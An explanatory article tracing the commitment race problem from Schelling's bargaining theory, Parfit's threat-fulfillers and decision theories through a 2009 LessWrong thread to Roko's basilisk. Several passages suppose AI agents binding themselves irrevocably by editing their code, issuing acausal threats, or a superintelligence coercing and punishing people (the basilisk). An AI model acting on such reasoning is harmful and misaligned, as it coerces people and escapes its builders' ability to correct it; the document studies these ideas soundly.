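# Origins of the commitment race problem in AI safety discussion

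## Background on commitment, threats and decision theory

A commitment race is a situation in which each of several agents wants to bind itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. An agent that visibly commits first can often make conceding the others' best option, so every agent has a reason to hurry. An agent in a hurry may commit before it has considered what the others are likely to do or whether the commitment is wise. If two agents irrevocably commit to incompatible demands, they may end up in a conflict that both would have made concessions to avoid.

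Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the risks of AI, named the commitment race problem in a 2019 forum post. People concerned with AI discuss it because artificial agents may be far better than people or governments at the things that make such a race dangerous. A program might bind itself permanently by rewriting its own code, and it might predict other programs closely enough to react to commitments they haven't announced. Most of the underlying ideas are much older, and none of them depends on AI. Economists and philosophers had worked out much of the problem by the mid-1980s.

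### Chicken in numbers

The usual illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. If both go straight they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. One driver's payoffs might look like this, and the other driver's are the mirror image:

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
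| Go straight | +1 | −10 |

Suppose one driver locks her steering wheel where the other can see it. He must now either swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10, so he swerves, and she gets +1 because she gave up her own option to swerve. Locking the wheel is a credible commitment, meaning that it binds her future conduct and the other driver believes she will keep to it.

Now let both drivers decide whether to lock the wheel before either can see what the other has done. Each locks it with probability q. A driver who has left the wheel free will still swerve on meeting one who has locked it, and two drivers with free wheels, by assumption, both swerve. The expected payoffs are:

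- committing: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−10) = 1 − 11q
- waiting: (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−1) = −q

If nobody else ever commits, committing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so drivers have a reason to start committing. If the other driver is certain to commit, waiting is better. The two options are equally good when each driver commits with probability q = 0.1. Both drivers then lock their wheels and crash 1% of the time, one wins and the other loses 18% of the time, and both swerve the remaining 81%. The wins and losses cancel, so the crashes alone give each driver an expected payoff of −0.1, compared with 0 if locks did not exist.

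A loss of 0.1 is small, and it shrinks as the cost of a crash rises. If a crash costs C instead of 10, then q = 1/C, the probability of a crash is 1/C², and each driver's expected loss is 1/C. If C is 1,000, the drivers collide once in a million meetings. People who understand the game and know how likely the other is to commit are more careful when the possible disaster is worse.

That reassurance depends on knowing q. A driver who thinks the other commits only one time in a hundred will expect 0.89 from locking the wheel and −0.01 from waiting, so she will always lock it, and if both drivers believe this, they will always crash. Most of the danger in a commitment race comes from errors like this, because the pressure to commit early pushes each side to act on a poor estimate of what the other is doing.

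### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956) had already described both halves of this calculation in words in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the book with a fundamental influence on game theory. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself, and that he then spent five years observing it in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

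He studied the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. A buyer and a seller may have a wide range of prices at which both would rather deal than walk away. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it, so the price depends on tactics rather than on the logic of the situation. He was interested in tactics that involve voluntarily and irreversibly giving up freedom, and he summed them up in a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

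In an example from Schelling, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he will not pay it, and a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could seek out the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer, so the bet works best when the third party is hard to reach.

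To isolate the logic, he imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's true limit, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, so that an oath takes effect when it is signed but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may then sign before either has read the other's letter, which commits them to incompatible positions and prevents a sale. This scenario, published six decades before the forum post, is a commitment race, though he did not call it that.

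The letters also show that a bargainer can benefit from not knowing what the other side has done, provided the other side knows this. If it knows that messages cannot reach him, it knows that news of its commitment cannot deter him from making his own. It then has to hold back, because only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

Threats follow the same pattern. Schelling was concerned with threats that the threatener does not want to carry out, either before or after the event. The threatener still has a reason to bind himself to the act, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the accident. Timing is also decisive for the target, who can do the forbidden thing, commit himself to doing it, or make himself unreachable before the threat arrives. He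 can also protect himself by showing that he is obstinate before the threatener is bound. If the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

Commitments in actual negotiations are much less firm than binding oaths. A union's officials may stir up the members so much that the officials would lose their posts if they settled for less than $2, and a government may negotiate under a law that it cannot change in time, but neither side can say exactly how firm such a position is. A skilful opponent can also help a party reinterpret its commitment and back down without disgrace. Schelling presented his world of binding oaths as a model that leaves out these practical problems. Part of the concern about AI is that software might make commitments as binding as those in the model.

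### When two commitments collide

Schelling's letters show that a collision is possible, but not how often it would happen among bargainers who can foresee it. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) took up that question. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) calls Crawford's paper the first formal analysis of the tactic.

In Crawford's model, as Dutta presents it, two players simultaneously announce their demands. If the demands are compatible, the game ends. If not, each player chooses whether to stick to her demand or accept the other's offer, and a player who backs down incurs a penalty. Neither player knows either penalty when making her demand, and afterwards each learns only her own. A high penalty helps a player because it in effect commits her to her demand. Each player therefore demands aggressively, hoping that her own penalty will turn out high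 and the other's low. If both are high, neither player backs down and they lose everything they were bargaining over.

Dutta reworked the result in a simpler version. The players divide a surplus of size 1, and the cost of backing down is larger than the whole surplus with probability q and zero otherwise. For every q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) in which the players fail to agree with probability q². When q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. Rational players can therefore knowingly risk disagreement, and when q is near 1, disagreement may be nearly certain.

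Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a bleaker conclusion with a simpler model. Their negotiators can make a binding commitment at a small cost. They repeatedly eliminate every strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does. If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain: one side takes the whole surplus, the other side takes it, or there is a high probability of conflict. Chicken has the same structure, with two solutions in which one driver commits and the other waits, and a third in which both randomize between committing and waiting.

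If each commitment holds only with some probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both sides demand everything. They end in conflict whenever both commitments hold, which happens with probability q². That is 25% of negotiations if each commitment holds half the time, and 81% if each holds nine times in ten. Short of perfect reliability, more reliable commitments therefore make conflict more likely. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, a later paper in the same line of work, limits this result to cases where the parties can attempt commitments only before the negotiation starts.

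In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the chance that a commitment holds does not depend on the size of the demand. Dutta found that changing this assumption removes much of the conflict. He let the penalty for backing down take any value over a range, and let both players observe the penalties, with a little noise, before deciding whether to concede. The more one player then demands, the less she leaves for her opponent, and the more likely he is to refuse to concede. Disagreement disappears when both players face the same uncertain penalty. It also disappears when their penalties are independent, provided that high penalties are sufficiently likely. Whether rational bargainers end up in conflict therefore depends on whether an extreme demand is harder to stay committed to than a modest one. That may well be true for a politician who answers to voters, but it is much less clear why it would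 be true for an agent that binds itself by editing its own code. Such an agent looks closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's more pessimistic model.

The outcome also depends on whether commitments are permanent. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, studied commitments that wear off at random and that negotiators can renew. The parties still begin with incompatible positions, but this only delays agreement until one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. The lasting disaster that worries writers on AI requires commitments that do not lapse.

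There is less laboratory evidence than theory, but on the whole it is more encouraging. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. A refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, only the responder could irrevocably commit to a minimum share before the proposal. In theory, a self-interested responder should demand 10 euros and get them. In practice, responders asked for roughly half, or a little more. In another version, both people could commit at the same time. In theory, proposers should not have committed, since they could always adjust their offer to whatever the responder had demanded. Many did so anyway, also to about half.

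Simultaneous commitments mostly did not produce the collisions one might expect. In the late rounds, almost no money was wasted in either version with commitments, while the plain game without them still produced costly refusals. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this pattern mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. An even split is also an obvious choice for two strangers, and these players had many rounds to learn. Agents with only one chance and no shared idea of a fair division would have neither advantage. An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) is less reassuring. Chlaß and Miettinen report that its responders committed themselves in much the same way whether or not they had information about the proposer's commitment, so the risk of an impasse did little to restrain them.

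### Parfit's threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

The economists' bargainers commit themselves through something outside their own character, such as a bet or an angry electorate. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked what would happen if people could change their character instead. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined people who are "transparent", meaning that they cannot deceive one another, perhaps because somebody has perfected the lie detector. They are also "never self-denying", meaning that they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves.

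He distinguished threats from warnings. When I say that I will do something unless you comply, I am giving a warning if doing it would hurt only you, and making a threat if it would be worse for both of us. Among transparent people who are never self-denying, threats are useless, since everyone can see that nobody would carry them out. The first person to become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when doing so is worse for him, gains enormous power. He can demand the largest share of any joint venture, and can even enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone. The others can protect themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who ignore threats even when doing so will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten them.

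Parfit tested the remedy with an imagined case in which you and I live alone on a desert island. You have turned yourself into a threat-fulfiller, and you make me work for you by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. Killing you would not help, because the bomb goes off unless you regularly dial a secret number. So I make myself a threat-ignorer, in a way that you can see, and my slavery ends. Parfit remarks in an aside that you had foolishly failed to threaten that you would ignore this change in me. The aside introduces the race, because the outcome depends on which of us commits first. I would have had no safe way out if you had bound yourself in time to punish any such change, but you would have had no reason to start making threats if I had already become a threat-ignorer.

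Then, in a moment of forgetfulness, you demand a coconut that I have just picked and repeat your usual threat. I ignore it, as I am now disposed to do, and you blow us both up. Parfit says that my refusal was not rational. It was rational for me to acquire the disposition, given the misery of my slavery and the small risk of an accident, but the act it produced was disastrous for me and good for nobody. Having had a good reason to become someone who would act this way does not make the act rational. Parfit calls this being "rationally irrational".

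In an appendix to the book, Parfit considers what happens when everybody reasons in this way. Each person would probably do better, whatever the others do, to become both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer. But if everyone does so, they may all be worse off than if no one had. Nobody can profit from threats any longer, because everyone ignores them, and each person faces some risk that somebody will one day forget this and make a threat. Becoming trustworthy, by contrast, lets people keep agreements that benefit everyone. Parfit's people are transparent, meaning they can see one another's dispositions, so their disasters come from such lapses of memory. If they were not transparent, or could change their own dispositions before seeing other people's, threats against people who ignore them would be the norm.

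The philosopher David Gauthier did not accept the verdict on the coconut. He held that an act is rational if it flows from a disposition that it is rational to have, and at one stage he accepted that I should refuse and be blown up. He later revised this view, holding that acting on the disposition is rational only if I still have reason to believe that acquiring it made my life go better. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied by adding details to the story. Suppose that being a threat-ignorer saved my life some years ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so I will soon be free if I hand over the coconut. Because the disposition has done me more good than harm overall, the revised view still implies that I should refuse and die. Parfit granted that a person might do better by believing a view like Gauthier's, but argued that the usefulness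 of a belief is no evidence that it is true.

This disagreement matters a great deal for commitment races because it affects how easily an agent can commit itself. If Parfit is right, an agent that reasons correctly at the critical moment will back down unless some device disables its reasoning. Setting up such a device takes resources, and other agents may be able to see it. If Gauthier is right, an agent can commit itself instantly, without a bomb or a bet, just by thinking in a certain way.

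### Decision theories and acausal trade

Later writers on the problem continue this dispute in the vocabulary of decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. The two usually agree, but they differ in a standard example called Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed one. A follower of EDT takes only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the $1,000,000 is inside.

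Both theories recommend swerving when the other driver has visibly locked her wheel. Anyone who commits first can therefore easily exploit an agent that follows either theory, which gives the agent a strong reason to commit before others do.

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory (TDT). Under TDT, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of the computation it runs, and so as though it were also choosing for any other agent that runs the same computation. Parfit had made an exception in his appendix for the case where one person's becoming a threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer caused everyone else to become one too, since nobody would then gain from doing so. He thought this unlikely in a large society. Two copies of one program would act alike without either influencing the other, because the reasoning that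 leads one to commit itself leads the other to do the same. In the game of Chicken above, two copies that each commit with probability q both have an expected payoff of −10q², which is highest when q is zero, so under TDT exact copies would not commit. Agents that differ from one another cannot rely on this reasoning.

An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) acts on the policy that looked best from an earlier state of belief, and does not revise that policy in light of what it observes later. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only its current situation refuses, because paying would just lose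 it $100. The updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 less half of $100) and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

An updateless agent does not need Schelling's devices, because it behaves as if it had bound itself at the outset. When it meets a driver who has locked her wheel, it follows the policy that would have been best before it looked. If the other driver could foresee that policy, the best one may be to go straight even when her wheel is locked, because foreseeing this gives her no reason to lock it. This makes the updateless agent something like a threat-ignorer by conviction and brings it close to Gauthier's side of the argument. It also risks the same accident, because if its early beliefs about the other driver were wrong, it drives straight into a car that will not turn.

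Working out the result of a calculation can count as an observation. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the results of calculations that one has not yet carried out. For example, someone who has never worked out the millionth digit of pi does not know whether it is odd, even if she lacks no information about the world outside her head. Similarly, an agent that holds a copy of another agent's program can find out what the other will do only by working through the program, even though the program already determines it. Finishing that calculation is like opening Schelling's letter, so an agent that fears what it may find has a motive to commit itself before it has finished thinking.

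Prediction also underlies acausal trade, a bargain between agents that cannot communicate and act only on predictions of each other. For example, two civilisations might be too far apart to exchange signals, but know enough about each other to predict each other well. Each can use a stock of material to make something worth 1 to itself or something worth 3 to the other. Each predicts that the other will be generous only if it is generous too, so both make what the other values, and each ends with 3 instead of 1. A follower of CDT would decline, because her choice has no effect on the distant party. An acausal threat has the same form, with a harm in place of the benefit. Because the civilisations exchange no messages, the date of a message cannot settle which of them committed itself first. Writers on the problem instead use what they call logical time, which orders decisions according to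 which computation depends on the other.

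## The 2009 discussion of which agent decides first

The idea of ordering decisions by which depends on which, rather than by when they are made, came up in August 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky had often mentioned his timeless decision theory there without setting it out. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish the theory soon, and in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) he assembled an alternative from the forum's discussions, which became known as updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky posted a summary of his theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), on 19 August, and Dai posted a counterexample in the comments the same day. Kokotajlo's 2019 post on commitment races links to this page.

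Yudkowsky's summary starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how both machines work, but has not done the sum, is unsure what either will show. If she learns that the one on Mars shows 56,088, she knows what the one on Venus shows, although neither machine affects the other. Her uncertainty about the arithmetic links the two results. TDT relies on the same link between agents that run the same computation, and the people in the thread called it a logical correlation.

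Yudkowsky said the theory solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He also listed what it could not yet handle, including computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly, as two agents do when they try to outguess each other.

He also wrote that needing to make precommitments is "an expensive retreat to second-best" and a sign that an agent is not reflectively consistent, meaning that it would want to replace its own way of making decisions if given the chance. On this view, a driver who has to lock her steering wheel has a defective decision theory, since a better one would have let her go straight without the lock.

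### Sending a defector to play against TDT agents

Dai's counterexample uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. These are one player's payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

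Omega, a powerful being in many of these thought experiments, runs a game for three programs. Two are Omega's own. They follow TDT, cannot modify themselves, and have unrelated goals, paperclips for one and staples for the other. You design the third. Omega shows your program's code to the other two, then picks two of the three at random to play once, without telling either which opponent it has.

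Suppose you submit a program that follows CDT. It will defect, because its choice has no effect on the other player's. Omega's programs can predict this. Each is equally likely to play against Omega's other program or against yours, and Omega's two programs will make the same choice. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 2.5 (half of 5), while defecting has a payoff of 1. So they cooperate, and your program gets 6 if it plays. If you had submitted a TDT program, everyone would have cooperated and yours would have got 5. Dai concluded that you should submit the CDT program even if you follow TDT yourself.

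Another commenter set the case in two universes populated by TDT agents. Alice is born in one and follows TDT like everyone else. Bob is born in the other with a mutation that makes him follow CDT. Both spend their lives playing against neighbours who cannot tell them apart from anyone else, and Bob does better than Alice. A commenter asked what would keep the number of Bobs small.

With Dai's payoffs, nothing would stop defectors from spreading for a long time. If a share p of the population defects, a cooperator gets 5 − 5p on average and a defector gets 6 − 5p, so defectors always get 1 more. The TDT agents still have reason to cooperate until p reaches 0.8. By then the average payoff has fallen from 5 to 1.8, and if p rises any further, everyone defects and gets 1. Parfit had described the same pattern among his threat-fulfillers.

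Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success only on problems where an agent's payoff depends solely on what it decides. The example fell outside that class, he said, because Omega's programs also responded to how your program would react to them. He then asked why Omega's programs should respond so meekly, when they might instead defect whenever you submit a CDT program, to give you a reason to submit a TDT one. Whether they could do so depended on "who acts first" in a negotiation between timeless agents, which he called an open problem.

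Dai then considered a version in which you play in person. Omega's programs read your code and move first, and you see their move before you choose. Before the game starts, you may rewrite yourself as a CDT agent. The programs could adopt a rule of defecting if you do, and you could adopt a rule of rewriting yourself anyway. Each rule is meant to deter the other. If the programs give way, you get 6 when you play and each of them expects 2.5. If you give way, everyone gets 5. If neither side does, everyone gets 1. Each side most wants the other to give way, but would rather give way itself than have neither do so, which makes this a form of Chicken. Dai asked who would win, and could say only that it would be whoever moved first logically, if anyone did.

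Dai suggested that the answer might depend on what the players know about the population. Suppose Omega usually invites agents that followed CDT from the start. If you rewrite yourself to follow CDT, the programs see only your new code and cannot single you out. To punish you, they would have to defect against the ordinary CDT agents too, so their threat would not be very credible, while yours would be. Dai admitted that he could not formalize credibility among agents of this kind. Another participant answered that the programs could still suspect a plot. As more agents rewrite themselves this way, he argued, others will be less likely to believe that a CDT agent began as one, so positions that let an agent move first are "a limited resource".

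Yudkowsky compared the submitted program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. Cardboard cannot respond to anything, so it comes first in the logical order, but for the same reason it cannot adapt to a more complicated problem. Somebody also has to decide what to write on it. If that person writes "D" because they expect the TDT programs to cooperate anyway, their choice already depends on a prediction of what those programs will choose, and it is no longer clear that the person's choice came first. The same doubt applies to a driver who locks her wheel because she predicts that the other driver will swerve. This was Yudkowsky's best argument in the thread, but it does not show who would win. He conceded that the real issue was his theory's incomplete treatment of logical order. Dai agreed that this was a big part of the puzzle, but guessed that solving it would still leave something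 unexplained.

### Logical order and "stupid winners"

Dai had already proposed a definition of logical order, in which agent B comes before agent A if A can simulate B but B cannot simulate A. A can simulate B if it has B's program and enough computing power to run it or to analyse it by reliable shortcuts. B can then treat A's decision as a response to its own, while A has to take B's decision as given.

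Under this definition the better predictor moves second, which is a bad position in Chicken. If A is the better predictor and works out that B will go straight, A has to swerve. Yudkowsky accepted that going second was a disadvantage here, since the opponent can throw away the steering wheel and get away with it every time, but he did not accept that more computing power should put an agent in that position. He argued that a rational agent should never regret having more power, because it can always use less, or having more knowledge, because it can always follow the strategy it would have used in ignorance. He added that if both agents want to be logically first, probably neither will be, so there may be no fixed order of decisions.

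One comment suggested that the agents might randomize instead, as players do in games with simultaneous moves. That would not remove the danger entirely, since drivers who lock their wheels at random still sometimes crash.

Dai saw two obstacles to using less computing power on purpose. If the other agent reasons the same way, it may cut back too, and neither gains anything. And an opponent too weak to simulate you cannot check that you have cut back. An agent known to lack computing power has neither problem, so its weakness seems to give it the advantage of moving first. Dai called this "stupid winners" and asked why TDT should lead to it. He also wondered whether his complaint was fair, since people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem have the same complaint about the supposedly stupid people who take one box and get the million.

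Yudkowsky thought computing power was irrelevant. In simple cases the core of a TDT decision takes very little calculation, so an opponent that cannot follow it is too weak to use TDT at all. He found it odd to suppose that agents would compete to be stupider, and he did not concede that TDT rewarded stupidity. He thought something much crazier than a shortage of computing power might let an agent move logically first, such as believing a conclusion while knowing that it does not follow. Minds shaped by natural selection might be capable of that, and civilizations descended from them might therefore be able to move first. He considered the idea far too dangerous to try, given how little he understood.

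Much of this disagreement depends on the claim that an agent "can always use less". As with Schelling's letters, ignorance helps only if the other side knows about it. A powerful agent can run a simulation in private, so its restraint is harder to verify than an unopened letter. Yudkowsky's principle holds for an agent that can prove it has not looked, or that what it saw will not affect its choice. If the agent can prove neither, a weaker opponent may expect it to look and give way, and may commit itself on that basis.

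### Games in which it is better to go second

One commenter objected that going second seemed bad only because everyone kept choosing examples in which it was. In war, a commander who knows the enemy's plans and keeps their own secret has an advantage. Logical order differs from order in time in this example, since reaching an objective first can also be a great advantage. In a negotiation where neither buyer nor seller is sure of the fair price, each may prefer the other to name a figure first. In practice, the party with more knowledge or more at stake, usually the seller, often names one first.

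Dai agreed and added the example of rock-paper-scissors, in which a player who can predict the opponent always wins. Yudkowsky tried to describe the predictor as moving first, because it could settle in advance on a rule such as playing rock against scissors. Dai answered that his move might depend on an enormous number of digits of pi, which he could compute and Yudkowsky could not. The rule would then be useless, because Yudkowsky could not work out which move it called for.

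Yudkowsky asked what would happen if both sides had equal computing power, as in a tournament where each program reads the other's code and has 100 million steps to choose its move. Dai thought this game was easy to solve. Each program could start from a random number, apply a standard scrambling function repeatedly until it had nearly run out of steps, and let the result determine its move. Since the function has no known shortcut, an opponent with the same number of steps could not finish the calculation in time to exploit the answer.

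A stubborn player in Chicken benefits if her opponent can foresee that she won't yield, but a player whose move can be foreseen in rock-paper-scissors always loses. A seller who names a price may also reveal what he knows about the market. An agent therefore has a reason to avoid knowledge and make itself predictable only when a stubborn move makes conceding the other side's best response. Bargaining meets this condition whenever one side can make a firm final demand, which is why Schelling's oaths worked. An agent that expected to face both kinds of game would want to predict well and also be able to show, when it mattered, that it had made no prediction.

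### A simulation that leaves both players worse off

In another part of the thread, Dai described a case in which one player's greater power hurts both. Two agents play a single Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second sees the first's move before making its own. They reason similarly, so their decisions are correlated, though not perfectly.

Under ordinary probabilistic reasoning, the correlation disappears once the second player has seen the first move, because there is nothing left to infer about it. An updateless agent does not revise its beliefs in this way, so the correlation remains for that agent, and it can still cooperate.

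If the second player has enough computing power to simulate the first perfectly, it can work out the first player's move by calculation alone. It is then no longer uncertain about that move, and without uncertainty there is no logical correlation between their decisions. The second player can't infer anything about the first player's choice from its own, so it defects. With the payoffs in Dai's earlier example, defecting gives it 6 instead of 5 if the first player cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the first player defected. The first player foresees this and defects too, because cooperating would give it 0 and defecting gives it 1. Both get 1, although both would have got 5 if they had cooperated.

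This result depends on a part of UDT that Dai had left unfinished. Nobody had a working theory of logical uncertainty, so *Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow estimates the logical consequences of each choice. If this subroutine is designed to be as accurate as possible, it will run the full simulation whenever it can, which destroys the correlation. The second player might do better with a less accurate subroutine, but in Dai's formulation the agent chooses only its own output, not how the subroutine works. Dai added the difficulty to his "pile of unsolved problems".

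Vladimir Nesov, who had helped develop the updateless approach, questioned whether the simulation would give a definite answer. The first player's move might depend on the second's, so the second player would find only a rule linking the two. Dai replied that a stronger second player could keep simulating until the first ran out of time and had to produce a move. Nesov considered exact simulation a crude method, since one can prove general facts about a program without running it. When Nesov asked why the second player would bring about mutual defection, Dai answered that his theory gave it no choice.

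A later reader asked how the first player could foresee any of this, since it was too weak to simulate the second. The first player would have to reason that an agent able to simulate it would do so, conclude that their decisions were uncorrelated, and defect. This needs only a general belief about how powerful agents behave, which could be wrong. The stupid winner in Chicken relies on the same kind of belief. A weak driver who goes straight because strong drivers usually give way will crash if she meets one who does not.

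Dai's example gives a reason for committing before thinking, though it is not a commitment race, because neither agent gains by going first. If the second player had visibly bound itself to copy the first player's move, the first would have had to choose between a payoff of 5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and both would have cooperated. The second player has to make this commitment before it runs the simulation, because afterwards it would rather defect.

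### Yudkowsky on logical threats

If an agent can gain by deciding logically first, it can also use that position to make threats. Yudkowsky answered that an agent can't simply assume "If I do X, they'll do Y", because the other agent can choose how to respond. The other agent should not respond to most logical threats, since doing so gives others a reason to make them, and should respond only to offers it wants to encourage.

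He gave an example of each. If another agent offers to exchange silver for gold at a rate that benefits both of you, you should be disposed to accept. If it has bound itself to destroy the universe, including both of you, unless you pay a ransom, you should be disposed to refuse and die. He applied this even to an opponent that had bound itself to ignore your decision.

This policy is close to that of Parfit's threat-ignorer and carries the same risk, since an agent that refuses loses everything when its opponent is already bound to ignore its decision. Yudkowsky's defence has to be that the policy makes such opponents rarer, because agents that choose whether to become threateners will see that they gain nothing by it. This defence is much weaker against an opponent that makes threats by accident or from madness. Yudkowsky raised the matter in passing, as one of several "scary issues", and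 did not say how an agent should tell a threat from a hard bargain.

### What the thread did not foresee

In Yudkowsky's mutual suicide, two commitments collide, but he mentioned it as something a sound policy might occasionally lead to, not as the likely result of agents competing to commit first. A newcomer called RickJS came closer to that idea on 28 August. He imagined a driver who throws out his steering wheel, looks up, and sees the other driver's wheel already flying through the air. Each would then have a few moments to reflect on the claim that one always gets away with it. The image was easy to miss in a long comment that also covered gunfights and nuclear arsenals and included a request for votes, and someone replied that the comment was incomprehensible.

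The participants also paid little attention to haste. Their agents decide first because of what they can or cannot compute, and they face no deadline that would make them commit before they understand the situation. In the thread, an agent benefits from knowing less about its opponent, but nobody pointed out that this agent would also know less about whether its commitments were wise.

Dai and Yudkowsky also gave some related advice to people who might build AI. Dai argued that people who do not yet follow TDT may not want to start. Yudkowsky thought that a small group whose members decide alike, but differently from everyone else, might get away with defecting, because its defection would hardly change what the larger group does. Agents could not gain this independence by deliberately adding randomness to their decisions, since others would think of the same trick. Independence might therefore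 be irreplaceable, and he suggested that the builders of a friendly AI avoid designs that give it up needlessly. He was unsure of this too, and said he would not try most of these ideas in real life. Neither he nor Dai warned that an AI might bind itself disastrously before its builders could stop it.

A comment added to the thread seventeen years later offered an explanation for why Dai's first example had been so hard to resolve. The formal versions of UDT that people developed after 2009 were meant for games of pure coordination, in which every player ranks the outcomes the same way. Newcomb's problem can be treated as such a game, but the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken cannot.

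## Acausal threats and logical updatelessness, 2010 to 2018

People on LessWrong separately pursued two questions that the 2009 thread had left open. The first was how to treat a threat from an agent that you can only imagine. The second was how long an agent should calculate before settling on a policy, given that further calculation may weaken its position. Kokotajlo's 2019 post drew on both discussions, and participants in the second had already come very close to his conclusion.

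### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligent AI built to do as much good as possible. Such an AI would prefer to have existed sooner, because it could then have prevented more suffering and death. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had foreseen it but had not given all they could to the cause, perhaps by simulating them if they had died. Punishing them could not change the past, but people who thought carefully about such an AI beforehand might foresee the punishment and give more to escape it, which would be the AI's reason for having a policy of punishing. Anyone who had never thought about such an AI would be safe, because the threat could not have influenced them. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills people who look at it.

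Yudkowsky deleted the post and barred the topic from the forum for several years. He wrote at the time that thinking in detail about a superintelligence that might blackmail you is the only thing that could give it a motive to go through with the blackmail. He later said he had never thought the argument was sound. He objected that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself seemed to believe harmed its readers, and he worried that someone might find a version that worked. The deletion drew much more attention than the post would have, and many outsiders took it as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument.

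The standard reply is that an agent that ignores such threats gives nobody a reason to make them. Suppose the AI gains 10 when a victim gives in and loses 1 when it punishes a victim who refuses. If a victim gives in with probability p, threatening has an expected value of 10p − (1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 1/11. An AI that can predict each person therefore gains nothing by threatening someone who would refuse. An AI that knows only how people behave on average will threaten everyone if more than about 9% of them would give in, and will then punish those who refuse.

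This applies Yudkowsky's 2009 advice to a particular case, and like that advice it fails against an AI that has bound itself to punish regardless. But the basilisk has the further difficulty that nobody alive can predict a superintelligence well enough to distinguish one that would really punish from one that would merely benefit if people suspected it might. Its actual policy therefore doesn't affect what people do now, and once it exists, punishing anyone would only waste resources. Two AIs that could model each other closely would not have this protection.

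### Telling threats from offers

A rule of ignoring threats is useful only to an agent that can recognise them. Parfit's test was whether carrying out the act would be worse for both sides. That test works for the basilisk, but it also counts a house buyer's firm offer as a threat, because walking away from a price he could afford leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. To count the offer as ordinary bargaining, we have to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the two sides had never met. An offer makes the other party better off than this baseline and a threat makes them worse off, so the classification depends on which baseline we choose. The choice is much less obvious for agents that interact only by predicting each other, because they never meet at all.

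*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives an example of an arrangement that can be seen as either an offer or a threat. Its author, Abram Demski, worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Demski imagined an AI whose creator wants flowers planted, examines its code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The AI would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. If the baseline is that the AI does not exist, the creator is making a generous offer. If the baseline is that the AI exists and does as it likes, the creator is threatening to have prevented its existence unless it obeys, which is uncomfortably like the basilisk.

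Demski's agent compares policies without classifying the case. It does so from a state of belief in which it does not yet know whether it exists, and it chooses to plant because the creator never runs an agent that wouldn't plant. If it chose its policy after learning that it exists, planting would seem to have only a downside.

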